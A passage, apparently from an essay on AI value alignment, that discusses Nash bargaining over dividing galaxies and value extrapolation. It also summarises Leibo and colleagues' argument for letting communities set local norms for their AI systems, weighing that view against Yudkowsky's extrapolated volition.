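This is largest when t = 49.5, so the two groups split the remaining galaxies equally. The modest group ends up with 95 points and the ambitious group with 49.5. Waiting has raised the modest group's score by 5 points and halved the ambitious group's, although neither group's values have changed.

The Nash rule does this because its result doesn't depend on the scale of each side's utilities, so a faint wish for more galaxies counts as much as a passionate one. Maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities would give the modest group one galaxy at either time, as long as the designers kept the original scales. If they reset each group's scale to run from 0 to 100 when the modest group already had its galaxy, that group's faint wishes would again count as much as the ambitious group's, and the total would be almost the same however they divided the remaining galaxies.

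Extrapolating people's values requires choosing how rich the imagined people are, as well as how wise. Extrapolating what today's people would want after a million years of abundance may yield many more wishes that require vast resources than looking at what they want for their own lives now.

### Managing disagreement with local norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that the search for shared extrapolated wishes starts from the wrong question. They trace it to the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. They consider this axiom optional and probably false, since many disagreements persist among people with more education, information and time to think. They ask how people with different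 values can live together, rather than how to align AI with human values.

The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt from many different pieces. On this view, courts, customs and negotiation hold a society together even when its members disagree about the purpose of life. People may obey a judge because they accept the court's authority, because the state would punish them if they didn't, or out of habit.

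The same approach would give different communities different AI systems. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers may be unacceptable from one for technical support. If a single system has to suit everybody, its makers will design it for the least forgiving setting, and it will be bland everywhere else. Leibo and colleagues would give AIs more information about their surroundings, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and keep updating those systems as the norms change. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over the systems, but the companies that make the underlying models would still set basic safety rules.

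This is only partly fair as a criticism of Yudkowsky. He hopes that extrapolated wishes will agree, but he also plans for cases in which they don't, and he would leave people free to make personal choices, such as which pizza to eat. Leibo and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that treating one imagined agreement as authoritative may lead its designers to dismiss everyone who doesn't fit it. They also point out that even a goal such as preventing human extinction involves choices about values once somebody has to say what people should sacrifice for it.

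Their proposal works best where one community's choice has little effect on others, as with the two assistants. The paper includes no experiment comparing separate AI policies with a common one, so it is unclear how much separate policies would reduce conflict. Local norms also help much less when a dispute is about what people owe to outsiders or to members who can't protect themselves. The paper's own example of a disliked law that held because the state enforced it is school desegregation, which the US government imposed on Southern states against the local norm. Communities in the quilt would have to respect broader constraints of this kind, and somebody would have to choose those constraints for people who disagree about them.
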